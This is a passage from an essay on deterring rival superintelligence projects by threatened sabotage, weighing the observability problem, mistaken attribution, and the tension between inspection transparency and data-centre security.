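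Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops this last point. Rivals that watch data centres may miss an advance that comes from a better algorithm, or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. To see how common the second mistake could be, suppose that one in five of a rival's large projects is forbidden, and that intelligence agencies flag 70 per cent of the forbidden projects and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. Then 36 per cent of the projects they flag are lawful. A government might accept that error rate when requesting an inspection, but it would be reckless to blow up a power station on the same evidence.

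Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not require perfect information or perfectly clear limits. The earlier models show that this is true, and the threat of sabotage may make a cautious leader hesitate even if the sabotage would probably fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests ways to make the threat less dangerous, such as building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explaining beforehand what would provoke one. It also favours more transparency between rivals, which would reduce mistaken attacks.

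Those measures would help, but some of them work against each other. A country that expects sabotage has good reason to bury its data centres, scatter its chips and keep its staff away from foreigners. These steps make verification harder, and an honest government would take them for the same reasons as a cheating one. Inspectors who learn where the chips are and how the cooling works also learn how to attack both. If states rely on sabotage to enforce an AI agreement, the trade-off between transparency and security becomes more severe, and governments may refuse the inspections that the agreement needs.

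The escalation risk is hard to judge because it depends heavily on what the victim thinks has happened. Data centres can catch fire and training runs can fail by accident. During a dispute over a suspected violation, a government that suffered such a failure might blame its rival and retaliate. It could use the incident channel to ask whether the rival was responsible, and the rival could use it to deny involvement. But a government that had carried out the sabotage would also deny it, so even a truthful denial would do little to reassure the victim.
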